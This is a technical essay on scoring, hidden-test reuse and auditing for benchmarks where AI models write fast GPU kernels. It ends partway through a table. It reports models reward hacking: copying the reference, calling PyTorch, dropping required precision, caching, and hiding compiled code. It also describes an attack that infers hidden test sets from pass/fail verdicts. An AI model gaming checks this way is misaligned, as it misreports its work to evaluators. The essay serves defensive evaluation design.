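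CUDA Agent's experiments show the danger of relying too much on expected scores. According to the table, its stepped reward gives a model no reason to go from a 2× speedup to 3×. Dai and colleagues compared it with a reward equal to the program's speedup over compiled PyTorch, which keeps rising as programs get faster. The model trained on the stepped reward beat compiled PyTorch on 96.8% of tasks, and its correct kernels had an average speedup of 2.11×. For the model trained on raw speedup, the figures were 60.4% and 1.25×. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to outliers and to easy tasks, where a large speedup takes little skill and can dominate the training. Both rewards gave −1 for a wrong program, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of that penalty. The pass rates were similar, at 98.8% with the stepped reward and 96.8% with raw speedup.

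The same paper offers some evidence that self-testing helps. During training, CUDA Agent could compile, check and time its kernels over as many as 150 turns per task. A version trained to write each kernel in one go, without that feedback, had a pass rate of 77.1%.

### When an honest failure earns nothing

Under a flat zero, an honest attempt that fails scores the same as no attempt. The rule is meant to make wrong answers worthless, but it can also make cheating the highest-scoring option on tasks that a model is unlikely to solve. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of writing a correct program with a 2× speedup, for an expected score of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. If it instead submits a program that skips the work, with an apparent speedup of 5× and a 10% chance of passing the check, its expected score is 0.5. If partial credit gave an honest program 1.6 for being right on 80% of the problems at 2×,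 cheating would be the worse choice.

Reinforcement learning can amplify this. Kevin's training method compares 16 attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. If all 16 fail, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If 15 fail and one cheats successfully, the cheating attempt gets

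√15 ≈ 3.9

and each of the others gets about −0.26. The 3.9 doesn't depend on how much the cheat earned, because the division cancels the size of the reward. A limit on the credit for speed therefore doesn't help in this situation.

Baronio and colleagues found that smaller models, including one with 7 billion parameters, often copied the PyTorch reference into their answer or wrapped their own kernel in code that called PyTorch whenever the kernel failed. They suggest that when a model can't write correct kernels, the hacked ones are probably the only ones that receive any reward, so training reinforces them disproportionately. An all-or-nothing score encourages fallback code like this wrapper. The wrapper would be sensible for a user who only wants right answers, but the training was meant to teach the model to write kernels.

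The team switched to a more capable base model, whose honest attempts were more likely to succeed. But on chains of operations, the stronger model still sometimes rewrote only the easy steps and left the computationally heavy one, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. The team then gave a score of zero to any answer that used PyTorch's built-in operations.

Dr. Kernel's results also suggest that blocking cheats matters for training as well as for fair scores. Its harness records which kernels run and marks a program as incorrect if none of the model's own kernels do. Training without this check stopped making progress after about 50 steps. With the check, the share of hacked kernels from the 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 20% to about 3% on KernelBench's chains of operations.

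A correctness check can steer a search away from a task's purpose if it doesn't test for that purpose. In *KernelBench-Hard*, Arledge (2026) gave AI agents seven GPU problems and published 84 transcripts of their work, with notes on reward hacking. Only programs that passed a correctness check got a score, which was their speed as a share of the hardware's limit. On two of the problems, the easiest way to get a high score was something other than writing a fast, correct kernel.

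One of the two problems requires softmax with Kahan summation, which tracks the rounding error in each addition and corrects for it. Agents that left out the correction still passed, because the test inputs didn't include the extreme values that reveal the errors, and their programs ran about twice as fast. An agent that included the correction had more code to get wrong, and so a greater risk of scoring zero, and its program ran about half as fast. The other problem requires matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers. Agents that converted the numbers to a 16-bit format reached 80% to 90% of the hardware's limit without doing the 8-bit work. An AI judge caught only some of these cases.

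Partial credit wouldn't have closed either gap, since the programs passed every test. If no test detects lost precision, a search for speed will tend to produce less precise programs. Arledge therefore uses audits as well as tests. According to Manifund's *kernelbench an independent benchmark for ai automated gpu kernel engineering*, a page where Arledge applies for funding, every result is audited for reward hacking before it goes on the leaderboard, and these audits have disqualified several impressive-looking results.

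A designer can reduce the incentive to cheat by scoring honest failures and detected cheating differently. Suppose an honest failure scores 0 and detected cheating scores −1. If the harness recognises every blocked cheat as one, the cheat in the example is worth

0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4

and an honest attempt, or none at all, is better. CUDA Agent's −1 doesn't have this effect, because it applies equally to honest mistakes. The weak point of a separate penalty is the verdict, since a judge that mistakes an ordinary bug for cheating will punish the honest attempts that the rule is meant to protect.

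Another option is to let the AI system return the reference program unchanged for a score of 1×. A model that can't improve on the reference would then risk losing that score by submitting a program that might fail. This option suits a benchmark better than a training run. Under Kevin's formula, a copy of the reference would earn 1.3, the same as a new kernel that matched PyTorch's speed, so a weak model would learn to copy.

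### Graded feedback with a strict final score

A compromise is to give graded feedback while the AI system is working and apply all-or-nothing scoring only to its final submission. ProgramBench, a benchmark from Meta in which agents rebuild a program that they can run but not read, reports both kinds of score. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the grade is the share of tests passed, but a task counts as resolved only when every test passes. Vetto argues that many small checks like these also make a good training reward. ProgramBench doesn't score speed, but a speed benchmark with graded feedback would benefit from its rule that every test must fail on a dummy program, which ensures that an agent gets no credit for doing nothing.

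For a speed benchmark, the graded score must never make a wrong program look better than a correct one. Deb's rules lead to a simple formula:

```
if every answer is right:  development score = speedup
otherwise:                 development score = share of right answers − 1
```

A program that is right on 99% of problems scores −0.01 and one that is right on 40% scores −0.6, however fast they are. Every correct program scores above zero. The formula hardly changes the decision in the opening example, where the risky edit would score 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 0.02 = 1.79 on average, still less than 2. A search that has no correct program can now rank its failing programs by how many problems they get right, and it still has reason to be cautious and to test.

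Even with an all-or-nothing final score, a search guided by the share of tests passed can still favor programs that pass only the easy tests. In *SpecBench*, the search dropped a real compiler for a table of outputs. An all-or-nothing final score would reject the table, but by then the search has discarded the compiler, which was the better starting point. A designer can guard against this by keeping several different programs in the search and drawing new development problems at intervals, so that stored answers stop working.

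Language models can also use information that isn't part of the score. An error message that names the line where a program crashed gives a model more direction than a score change from −0.6 to −0.5. Baronio and colleagues compared two ways of generating 128 kernels per task. In one, a model wrote all 128 independently. In the other, it wrote 16 series of eight kernels and saw its previous attempts and their test results each time. Wrong kernels earned no credit in either case.

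| Model | Correct, 128 separate attempts | Correct, 16 series of eight | Speedup, separate | Speedup, series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before kernel training | 54% | 57% | 0.42× | 0.53× |
| Trained on single attempts | 73% | 82% | 0.70× | 0.85× |
| Trained over several turns | 76% | 82% | 0.65× | 1.10× |

All three models did better with feedback, including the two that had no training in using it. Some of the gain may come simply from building on an earlier kernel, but the results suggest that when a language model keeps scoring zero, a designer should start by improving the diagnostics and leave the reward for wrong answers at zero. Liu and colleagues do this in Dr. Kernel's training environment. When a program fails, the environment returns the type of error and its location in the code. When a program is correct, it returns a breakdown of its running time, which helps the model find the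 steps worth optimising.

The detailed feedback should come from development problems that aren't used in the final check, because every report also reveals something about the tests behind it. But the development problems should include every kind of problem in the final check. If the final check contains disconnected graphs and the development set has none, the feedback can't show that the fastest program never stops on them. The AI system will then submit that program and score zero, although one disconnected graph in the development set would have exposed the fault.

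## Using the same check many times

A held-out check gives a search some information even if the harness reports only "pass" or "fail". Each attempt is another chance for an incorrect program to pass by luck, and earlier results can guide later submissions. A check that is strict enough for one program may therefore be too lenient for a search that submits many.

### Passing by luck

Suppose a wrong program has a 5% chance of passing a check, as a program that fails on 1% of problems does when tested on 299 random ones. If a search submits 100 such programs and each passes or fails independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%. This is true even if the search submits all 100 at once and learns nothing from the verdicts. Generating new problems for each submission doesn't lower this chance, and it lets an AI system resubmit the same wrong program until it passes.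 On fixed problems, a resubmitted program normally gets the same verdict every time.

A longer check helps. To have less than a 5% chance that any of the 100 programs passes, the harness needs 757 problems instead of 299. For 10,000 programs, it needs 1,215. The number of problems grows slowly because each extra problem cuts a program's remaining chance of passing by 1%.

The harness can also retest the program the search chose, using problems generated after the choice. If that program is wrong, it has a 5% chance of passing, no matter how many others the search tried. This works only if the harness retests a single program. If it tests the ten fastest programs in order until one passes, and all ten are wrong, the chance that one passes is 40%. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 528 problems.

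In practice, a search mostly edits its previous program, so many of its submissions share a fault and pass or fail the check together. This makes the true figure lower than 99.4%, but the designer rarely knows by how much.

Luck also inflates speed scores. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "winner's curse" for the gap between the winning program's score and the expected score on fresh data from repeating the same search. A benchmark that compares AI systems, not just individual programs, should report that expected score and the number of attempts behind it.

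### What the verdicts reveal

Statisticians studied the second problem, learning from verdicts, well before AI systems wrote GPU kernels. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who tries to predict coin tosses from 10,000 columns of random numbers. The analyst keeps the columns that seem to match the tosses in both the training data and the held-out data, then combines the best 500 into one predictor. This predictor was over 63% accurate on the held-out data but only 50% accurate on new data, the rate expected from guessing. The analyst had used the held-out data only to choose columns, without copying any answers from it.

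Gallego proves a limit on how far this effect can go. Suppose the harness draws N problems at random and uses them for every attempt. A program earns a score on each problem, and B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible score. The search receives k bits of feedback in total, where one bit is one yes-or-no answer. The proof has three steps:

1. For a single program chosen before the draw, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality applies. The program's measured average exceeds its true average by more than r with a probability of at most e^(−2Nr²/B²).
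2. Each later program depends on the feedback so far. With k bits there are at most 2^k complete sequences of feedback, and at most 2^(k+1) programs that the search could ever submit. In principle, someone could list them all before the draw.
3. The chance that any program on the list exceeds the margin is at most the number of programs times the chance for one. Setting this equal to an acceptable risk β and solving for r gives the margin.

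r = B × √( ((k + 1) × ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )

The result holds for every search, honest or not, because the list covers everything the search could do.

Gallego works through a search with ten attempts, one bit of feedback per attempt and three configurations. With a 5% risk, the margin is

r = B × √( (11 × 0.693 + 3.00) / 6 ) = 1.33B

A margin of error of 1.33B is uninformative because a score can't be wrong by more than its whole range. Reducing the margin to a tenth of the range takes about 530 configurations. Gallego's own harness returned three precise speed readings per attempt, a total of 1,920 bits over ten attempts. With that much feedback, reducing the margin to a tenth of the range takes about 67,000 configurations.

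The difficulty in this example is mostly due to having only three configurations. Even for one program chosen in advance, three configurations give a margin of 0.71B, and a margin of 0.1B requires 150 configurations. The ten verdicts raise that requirement to 530, and each further verdict adds about 35. The figure of 67,000 is a guarantee against every possible search, but a real search can't use every digit of a timing because the last digits are mostly noise.

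### An attack that matches the limit

Gallego also shows that the limit can't be improved much, by describing an attack that inflates a score almost to that limit. The attack assumes that a program can recognise what kind of problem it has received and control its speed on each kind.

Suppose the harness holds 48 hidden graphs, sampled from 12 equally common kinds. The AI system submits a program that is slightly faster than a neutral program on kind 1 and slower by the same amount on kind 2. If this program scores higher than the neutral one, the hidden set contains more graphs of kind 1 than of kind 2. Five more comparisons show which kind is more common in each of the other pairs. The final program is fast on whichever kind in each pair has more hidden graphs and slow on the other.

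On new graphs the gains and losses cancel, so the program is no better than the neutral one. On the hidden set it looks better, because the AI system has fitted it to the accidents of that draw. For m kinds, where m is at most a quarter of N, the average inflation is at least

(σ / 8) × √(m / N)

where σ is the size of each gain or loss. With 12 kinds, 48 graphs and the largest possible σ, that is about 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. In Gallego's simulation it was 14 points, from only six yes-or-no answers. Gallego checked the proofs in the proof assistant Lean, taking two classical inequalities as given.

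The branches in Gallego's experiment showed that the assumption about recognising problems is realistic for GPU kernels. A very wide range of sizes stops only programs that list individual values. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, an attack that grouped the values inflated the score about 47 times as much as one that listed them individually.

Under an all-or-nothing correctness gate, an attacker can learn which kinds of graph are missing from the hidden set, because a program fails if it gives wrong answers on any kind that appears there. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds and still 48 hidden graphs, so that about 62 kinds are missing. The AI system makes 100 submissions, each deliberately wrong on a different kind. If a submission passes, that kind is missing. The system can then submit a program that is wrong on all 62 missing kinds and still passes, although it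 fails on 62% of new graphs. A program wrong on 62 kinds chosen without those verdicts would have practically no chance of passing.

### Giving the search less feedback

The number of possible feedback sequences drives the limit, so the harness can make a hidden set last longer by revealing less. For a pass-or-fail check, the same counting argument shows how many fixed problems are enough to keep the chance below 5% that any program wrong on at least 1% of problems gets through:

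| Use of the fixed problems | Problems that are enough |
|---|---|
| One program, chosen in advance | 299 |
| Up to 100 submissions, ending at the first pass | 757 |
| Up to 100 submissions, ending at the third pass | 1,495 |
| 100 submissions with any number of passes | 7,195 |

If a search stops at its first pass, every earlier result was a failure, so its submissions could have been listed in advance. If it can continue after a pass, each additional pass it is allowed multiplies the number of possible sequences of results. SparseValidate, one of two methods that Dwork and colleagues propose, limits this number by returning one-bit answers and stopping once it has given the rarer answer a set number of times.

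Their other method, Thresholdout, compares an average on the visible data with the same average on the held-out data. If the two agree within a threshold, the analyst gets the visible value, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they disagree, the analyst gets the held-out value with random noise added, and the method deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget reaches zero, the method returns no more values. In the coin-toss simulation, this prevented the false 63%. A speed benchmark could report a program's speed on the development problems in the same way, and give more information only if the hidden problems produce a clearly different result.

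Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler rule for the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.1×, a search whose programs measure 2.0×, 2.04×, 1.97× and 2.3× would receive scores of 2.0×, 2.0×, 2.0× and 2.3×. This hides the small fluctuations that an attack adds together. On an ordinary leaderboard, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while under the Ladder it grows only with a power of the logarithm of that number.

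The drawback is that the search can't detect small real gains until they add up to more than the margin. This problem gets worse when the harness must also guarantee every decision. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides such a guarantee for AI agents that improve a system step by step. Its method, REUSE, shows the agent only which proposed change was accepted, if any, and divides the permitted risk of error among all possible histories of such decisions. The researchers tested it on 200-round searches in which a language model proposed changes to a program that classifies land cover. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by rival methods brought no real improvement, while REUSE accepted no such changes. Its final systems were within 0.04 percentage points of the best rivals.

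By their formula, the smallest improvement that the method can reliably detect grows as the check is reused. Suppose there are 2,000 test problems, one proposal per round, a 5% risk of error, and old and new versions that differ on a tenth of the problems. The method can detect a gain of about 2.3 percentage points in the first round. By round 50, after five accepted changes, a gain has to be about 5.5 points to be detected.

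### How much harm reuse does in practice

These theorems describe the worst case, and ordinary competitions have done much better. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. The public scores showed little sign of overfitting, and the Ladder would have produced almost the same ranking. Their explanation is that people who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder's rule. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of over a hundred Kaggle competitions that also found little severe overfitting.

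Allouah and Duchi show why reusing a check may be less safe when a harness reports many scores. A developer who sees one overall score learns something only when a submission sets a new record, but with separate scores for several tasks, many more submissions can set a record on at least one. They prove that the number of test examples needed in the worst case then rises from the order of log k to the order of √k, where k is the number of submissions. For a million submissions, that is an increase from about 14 to 1,000, before constant factors.

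They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks by submitting random combinations of two models and merging them by majority vote. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, its final entry ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 48.5% of trials on average. When it saw the task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on all tasks, this happened in 95.2% of trials. The attack used thousands of submissions, which an automated search can easily make. A speed harness that reports a time for each configuration gives this more detailed kind of feedback.

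The most direct evidence from searches for fast code comes from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, the study by Zhao and colleagues discussed earlier, which was a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Three AI models each ran 100-step searches. On KernelBench, 73.8% of optimisations brought no gain in training. The study also covered ten problems from ALE-Bench, which asks for programs that find good solutions to tasks such as scheduling and packing. On those problems, 46.8% of optimisations improved the visible score but not the private one. The study counts both results as reward hacking.

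For kernels, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real gain grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that most of the legitimate gains come in the early steps and that later gains increasingly come from exploiting the visible test.

That is plausible, but the kernel result doesn't isolate the effect of reusing a test. A training run is a different kind of test from the visible one, and a new draw of the visible test might have confirmed many of the gains. Timing noise also produces some false gains, and a longer search creates more chances for them. The ALE-Bench figure is better evidence of overfitting because the visible score used a limited set of test cases and the private score used the full set.

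Asking the models to review their own search for signs of hacking helped only sometimes. On kernels, it lowered the hacking rate from 78.5% to about 60% in two of four set-ups and did not lower it in the other two. On ALE-Bench, one of the set-ups that helped on kernels raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

More optimisation can come with less hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search that repeatedly rewrote the software around an AI agent and kept the versions with the best grades. The grading included no kernel tasks and was separate from the score that each agent worked towards. On a subset of KernelBench, later versions hacked less than earlier ones. The study couldn't identify which rewrites were responsible, but the result is a reason to use one signal to guide the work and a separate one to select the winner.

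### A procedure for repeated use

A designer can combine these findings in five steps:

1. Give the AI system a set of development problems with full feedback, including errors, answers and timings.
2. Fix the number of submissions to the hidden check in advance, and choose the number of problems to match.
3. Generate new problems for every submission and return only "pass" or "fail".
4. When the search ends, have the developer name one program. Generate a final set of problems, test and time the program on it once, and publish the result whatever it is.
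5. Release the used problems as development problems, and never use them for a verdict again.

If each submission gets new problems, the search can't adapt to a particular set. A wrong program can then pass only by luck, so 100 submissions need just 757 problems each, compared with 7,195 in a fixed set. This also saves time. In the route-finding benchmark, suppose the reference takes 50 ms per graph and each candidate takes 25 ms. Running 100 candidates on 7,195 fixed graphs takes about five hours, while running both programs on 757 new graphs per submission takes about 95 minutes.

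The submission limit has to apply to all of a developer's accounts and agents together. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that under the Ladder, the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. A search that runs 20 agents in parallel and compares their verdicts should count as one participant. If a developer returns after failing the final test, the new attempt needs a new set of problems, and the published result should include the number of earlier final tests.

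Releasing used problems is an old practice. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets for a series of competitions and, after each round, turning the used one into a validation set, which developers may use for tuning. If a generator produces the problems, the designer only has to publish the old seeds. The extra development problems may or may not lead to better programs. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set in *SpecBench*, the gap between visible and held-out pass rates fell from 35 to 9 percentage points for a database but grew by 25 points for a C compiler.

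A test generator can also become less effective with reuse, even if its seeds are always new. Over many rounds, developers may learn from the results which input sizes and structures it tends to produce, and a shortcut that works for all of them will pass every test it generates. The designer should therefore reserve one generator, or at least some of its settings, for the final test and replace it from time to time.

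### Comparing results from different problems

When each submission is checked on new problems, two results are no longer exactly comparable. A route-finder that is wrong on 0.1% of graphs passes a check of 299 graphs 74% of the time. If two developers submit this program and get different sets of graphs, there is a 38% chance that only one passes. Similarly, if a program's speedup varies by about 20% from graph to graph, its average over 100 graphs can easily differ by 3% between two sets. A score of 2.05× in one round is therefore not evidence of progress over 2.00× in another.

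Testing all of a round's final programs on the same new set avoids this. To compare scores across rounds, the harness can rerun a few old programs on the new problems. Suppose a program that scored 2.00× last year scores 1.90× on this year's set. A new program that scores 2.10× on the same set is about 11% faster than the old one, not 5%. The benchmark has to keep the old programs and a machine that can run them, which costs little compared with a search.

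Experience with image recognition suggests that model rankings change less than scores when the test problems are replaced. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites work in which researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, following the original method as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new set was 11% to 14% lower, mostly because the new photographs differed slightly in kind, not because developers had overfitted to the old ones. Allouah and Duchi note that the relative progress from model to model was largely preserved. Comparing an old model's score on the old set with a new model's score on the new set could therefore have made a better model look worse.

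Fixed problems are still useful because they let people compare results over the years. Zhang and colleagues publish their test inputs, so anyone can repeat a result exactly and compare it with earlier ones. But developers can also run published tests privately as often as they like, and no submission limit can prevent that. A benchmark can therefore report results on both a fixed set, for comparison over time, and new problems, to decide whether a program earns credit. If scores on the fixed set keep rising while scores on new problems, adjusted with the old programs, stay level, developers have started to fit the fixed set and the designer should replace it.

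## Auditing programs that pass

A program can pass every correctness test and still owe its speed to a trick that none of the tests covers. Even with all the automatic checks in place, Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab advises designers to inspect any program with a high score by hand. Reading every program takes too long, so an auditor should begin with the quickest steps:

1. Compare the running time with the least time the hardware needs.
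2. Run the program again on another machine.
3. Scan the source code for known tricks.
4. Have a language model read the code, and then a person.
5. Try the program in real use.

An audit of only the fastest programs will miss modest false speedups, so the auditor should also check a random sample of the rest. By the rule of three, if 100 randomly chosen programs are all clean, the share of bad ones is probably below 3%.

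### Working out the hardware's limit

The Stanford lab gives a worked example for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in a 16-bit number format on an NVIDIA H100. Each of the 4,096² numbers in the result takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. The GPU can do about 990 trillion of these operations per second in this format. It must also read two matrices and write one, at two bytes per number. Its memory can move 3.35 terabytes per second.

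```
arithmetic:  2 × 4,096³ = 137 billion operations
             137 billion / 990 trillion per second = 0.138 ms

data:        3 × 4,096² × 2 bytes = 101 megabytes
             101 megabytes / 3.35 terabytes per second = 0.030 ms
```

The GPU can calculate and move data at the same time, so the shortest possible run time is the larger of the two times, 0.138 ms. If the reference program takes 0.5 ms, no program that does this calculation can have a speedup above 0.5/0.138 = 3.6×.

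Real programs take longer than the limit because the estimate assumes that the arithmetic units are never idle, launching the kernel takes no time, and each number moves only once. The lab therefore treats a time very close to the limit as another reason to inspect the program.

The limit must match the number format that the task requires. If a task requires 32-bit numbers, a program that secretly converts them to 16-bit ones can beat the 32-bit limit without beating the 16-bit one. The auditor should also check whether a different algorithm could explain the result. Strassen's method, for instance, multiplies large matrices with fewer operations than the formula assumes.

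A program that skips half the multiplications and takes 0.25 ms would still pass this comparison, because its time is nearly twice the limit.

### Rerunning and scanning

The second run should use a new process on a different machine, with a timer that the candidate can't access. A speedup that came from tampering with the harness or from leftover data will usually disappear in this run. The auditor should also compare the reference program's time with its earlier times, because anything that slows the reference raises the measured speedup.

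Changing the software version can help too. The faulty kernel that Wafer found ran only on an older version of AMD's software, and Wafer has decided to use the newer version for future evaluations. Wafer also releases unused GPU memory between timed runs, because old data at the same address could make the kernel's meaningless output look consistent. But a rerun doesn't expose a shortcut in the program itself, such as GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which would return its input unchanged on any machine.

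A scan of the source code can find some of these shortcuts. On KernelBench, the Stanford lab often saw programs that called PyTorch's own operations instead of a new kernel, and a search for the names of those operations finds most of these programs. Other programs contained a real kernel but never called it. The harness has to record which kernels run to catch those, as the one in Dr. Kernel does. A scan can also reject programs with long stretches of unreadable text, since agents have hidden compiled code there.

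In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe a system that combines several of these steps. KernelGuard applies rules written by experts, rejects physically impossible run times, and has a language model examine submissions. When the model flags a new trick with high confidence, the finding becomes another fixed rule. These rules take little computing time, always give the same verdict on the same submission, and can be inspected.

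The team used KernelGuard in three live contests for AMD GPUs with public evaluation code. Hacks fell from 3.45% of submissions (4,889 of 141,800) before it was in place to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) afterwards. These counts cover 32 days in total.

This is a before-and-after comparison, so KernelGuard may not be responsible for the whole drop. The contestants change over time, and a single automated agent can submit thousands of programs. If one agent had made 3,000 of the earlier hacked submissions and then left, the rate would have fallen to 1.4% without any new defence. The later figure may also leave out hacks that KernelGuard didn't detect.

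### Having a model read the code

Shetty and Jain (2025) used a language model as an auditor for GSO, a benchmark in which AI systems speed up real software projects. A submission succeeds if the software still works correctly and the speedup is at least 95% of what a human expert achieved. Their tool, HackDetector, gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's changes, the AI system's changes and short criteria for telling an improvement from a hack. GPT-5 reviews this material several times independently, and HackDetector uses the majority verdict.

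On average, HackDetector judged 30% of a model's attempts to be hacks. About two-fifths of these hacks failed the correctness tests, and the rest, 18% of all attempts, passed. Since some attempts failed, hacks must have made up more than 18% of those that passed. If 60% of attempts passed, for example, the share would have been 30%.

The speed requirement removed many of the remaining hacks, and the hack rate fell as Shetty and Jain raised the threshold. They conclude that most of these exploits were crude tricks that fail a demanding speed test. On KernelBench, by contrast, hacks produced some of the largest speedups. One likely reason is that GSO measures speed on varied workloads, while KernelBench times each program on a single kind of input.

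A majority vote reduces random errors. If each reading has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority of five readings is wrong only 5.8% of the time. But readings by the same model with the same criteria are likely to share mistakes, so even a unanimous vote can be wrong. Shetty and Jain tuned the system by checking hundreds of detected hacks by hand, which reveals false alarms but not the hacks the system missed.

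Zhang and colleagues had two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, judge the same 453 kernels, all of which had passed the hidden tests and were faster than PyTorch in its faster mode. Each model saw the reference program along with the kernel's source code and measured speed and memory use.

| Verdict | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Both judges flagged the kernel | 6 |
| Only GPT-5.5 flagged it | 34 |
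| Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged it | 8 |
| Neither flagged it | 405 |

The team reviewed the six kernels that both judges had flagged and confirmed four as hacks, 0.9% of the 453. The other two were legitimate kernels written for the exact sizes in the task: the kernel limited to 64 channels, and a vision model's kernel that handled only vectors of 128 numbers. The judges had followed instructions to consider whether a kernel was correct for arbitrary inputs, not just the tested sizes. KernelBench doesn't require that, so the instructions were wrong, and a third judge with the same instructions would probably have flagged both kernels too.

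### False alarms and disputed labels

Of the 48 kernels flagged by at least one judge, 42 were flagged by only one. Counting only the kernels that both judges flagged protects honest programs but can miss incorrect ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, the eight kernels that only Claude flagged contained incorrect algebra, but their errors stayed within the tolerance on the hidden tests. The team didn't count them as hacks. But a program should fail a correctness gate if any input that the task allows would push its error above the tolerance, whatever its author intended. Most of the 34 kernels that only GPT-5.5 flagged differed from PyTorch in unusual cases, such as undefined values in the input. The task description determines whether those differences are faults.

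Even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when hacks are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest programs. At the 0.37% rate that Baslak and colleagues measured with KernelGuard in place, 100,000 submissions would include 370 hacks. The judge would flag 333 of them along with 996 honest programs, so three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. At the earlier rate of 3.45%, about three-quarters of its flags would be right. This is a good reason to run the quicker steps first, because hacks are more common among programs that already look suspicious. A person should also confirm each flag before a program loses its score.

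People can also disagree about whether a kernel counts as a hack. Of the four confirmed hacks, Kimi K2.6's kernel had the wrong target values but probably gained no speed from the mistake, and the cumulative-product kernel was correct on ordinary numbers. A third, written by Gemini 3 Flash, had a speedup of only 1.1×. It describes an image by combining 32 vectors. After scaling each vector to length 1, it should have divided the combined vector by its measured length, but it always divided by the square root of 32. The result is right unless one of the vectors is zero or almost zero, which never happened in the tests.

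The fourth was a recurrent network written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also flagged it when acting as a judge. When the harness supplies no starting state, the reference program draws a random one, while Claude's version starts from zeros. After 512 steps, the starting state hardly affects the output, so the difference stayed within the tolerance. The speedup was 1.02×. Starting from zeros could count as a hack, but the task is partly at fault because the reference's output depends on random numbers.

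The most useful evidence for a disputed flag is an input that the task allows but the program gets wrong. Anyone can run it without having to guess what the program's author intended. The auditor should ask the model for such an input along with its verdict. Asking for one would also have corrected the judge that was wrong about the cumulative-product kernel. If no such input exists, the auditor should name the written rule that the program breaks, such as a ban on caching. If the program breaks no written rule, it should keep its score, and the designer can change the task for the next round.

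The auditor also needs to check programs that the judge accepted. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* reports a stratified audit, done by hand on kernels sampled from separate groups. It also compares its version of KernelBench's standard test with the benchmark's own code, and the two agreed 98.5% of the time. This comparison matters because a mistake in rebuilding a test can look like a fault in the programs.

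### Whether hidden tests still help

In EvilGenie, a study using 154 hard programming problems, Gabor and colleagues found that held-out tests added very little to an AI judge that looked for hacks by reading the code. For each problem, they held back 30% of the tests, up to 10, without telling the agents. They treated a program as suspicious if it passed every visible test but failed a held-out one.

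On the 145 problems with clear instructions, nine programs by the three commercial agents fit this description. Two were hacks, and three were rough heuristics, which work on many inputs but don't solve the problem in general. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow for a large test or failed on an unusual case. The held-out tests also missed some faulty programs. In three cases, Claude Code wrote a heuristic that passed every test because the benchmark's tests for that problem were poorly distributed.

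These results don't carry over directly to speed benchmarks, for three reasons. First, Gabor and colleagues wanted to identify cheating, so they counted an honest program that failed a held-out test as a false alarm. In a speed benchmark, that program should get no credit because it is wrong. Second, the held-out tests came from the same collection as the visible ones, so they included new examples but no new kinds of problem. Third, a reader can easily spot a table of answers in a short program, but many faults in GPU code are harder to see. A judge might not notice the slightly wrong constant that Gallego found in a cryptographic lookup kernel, but running the code on one test would expose it.

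The study may also overstate how well the judge performed. Gabor and colleagues reviewed the programs that at least one method flagged but only a sample of the others. They assumed that the rest contained no hacks, so a hack in one of those programs would not have counted against the judge.

Reading the code still helps detect caching, because an auditor can see where the program stores results even if neither its answers nor its timing reveal the caching. A speed benchmark therefore needs both tests and audits. The tests should come first because they remove many wrong programs before anyone has to read them.

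### Attacking the check before release

An audit finds a hack only after the harness has given credit to a bad program. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) look for weaknesses before a benchmark is in use. They first had three leading models try to pass 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks without doing the work. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%), although they could see only the task descriptions. Because the models were told to cheat, this result shows how many tasks are open to cheating, not how often models cheat in ordinary use.

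An AI judge classified each success as a hack or not. The team checked the first 49 tasks with a reported hack by hand and found no false alarms. With 49 checks, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%.

The method gives three roles to AI agents. A hacker tries to pass the check without solving the task. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the check to block that exploit. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the harness keeps the change only if the solver still passes. Otherwise, the fixer could block every exploit by rejecting every program. The cycle repeats up to 10 times, stopping early if the hacker fails three times in a row.

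The hacker in the loop can read the check's source code, which a contestant usually can't. On one task, reading the code led it to an exploit with a reported speedup of 93,862×. No hacker found that exploit in 49 attempts without access to the code.

The team used a relatively weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, as both hacker and fixer, then tested the improved checks against stronger models. The attacker received descriptions of exploits from public reports in some tests and had to find its own in the others.

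| Benchmark and attacker | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, known exploits (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62% | 0% |
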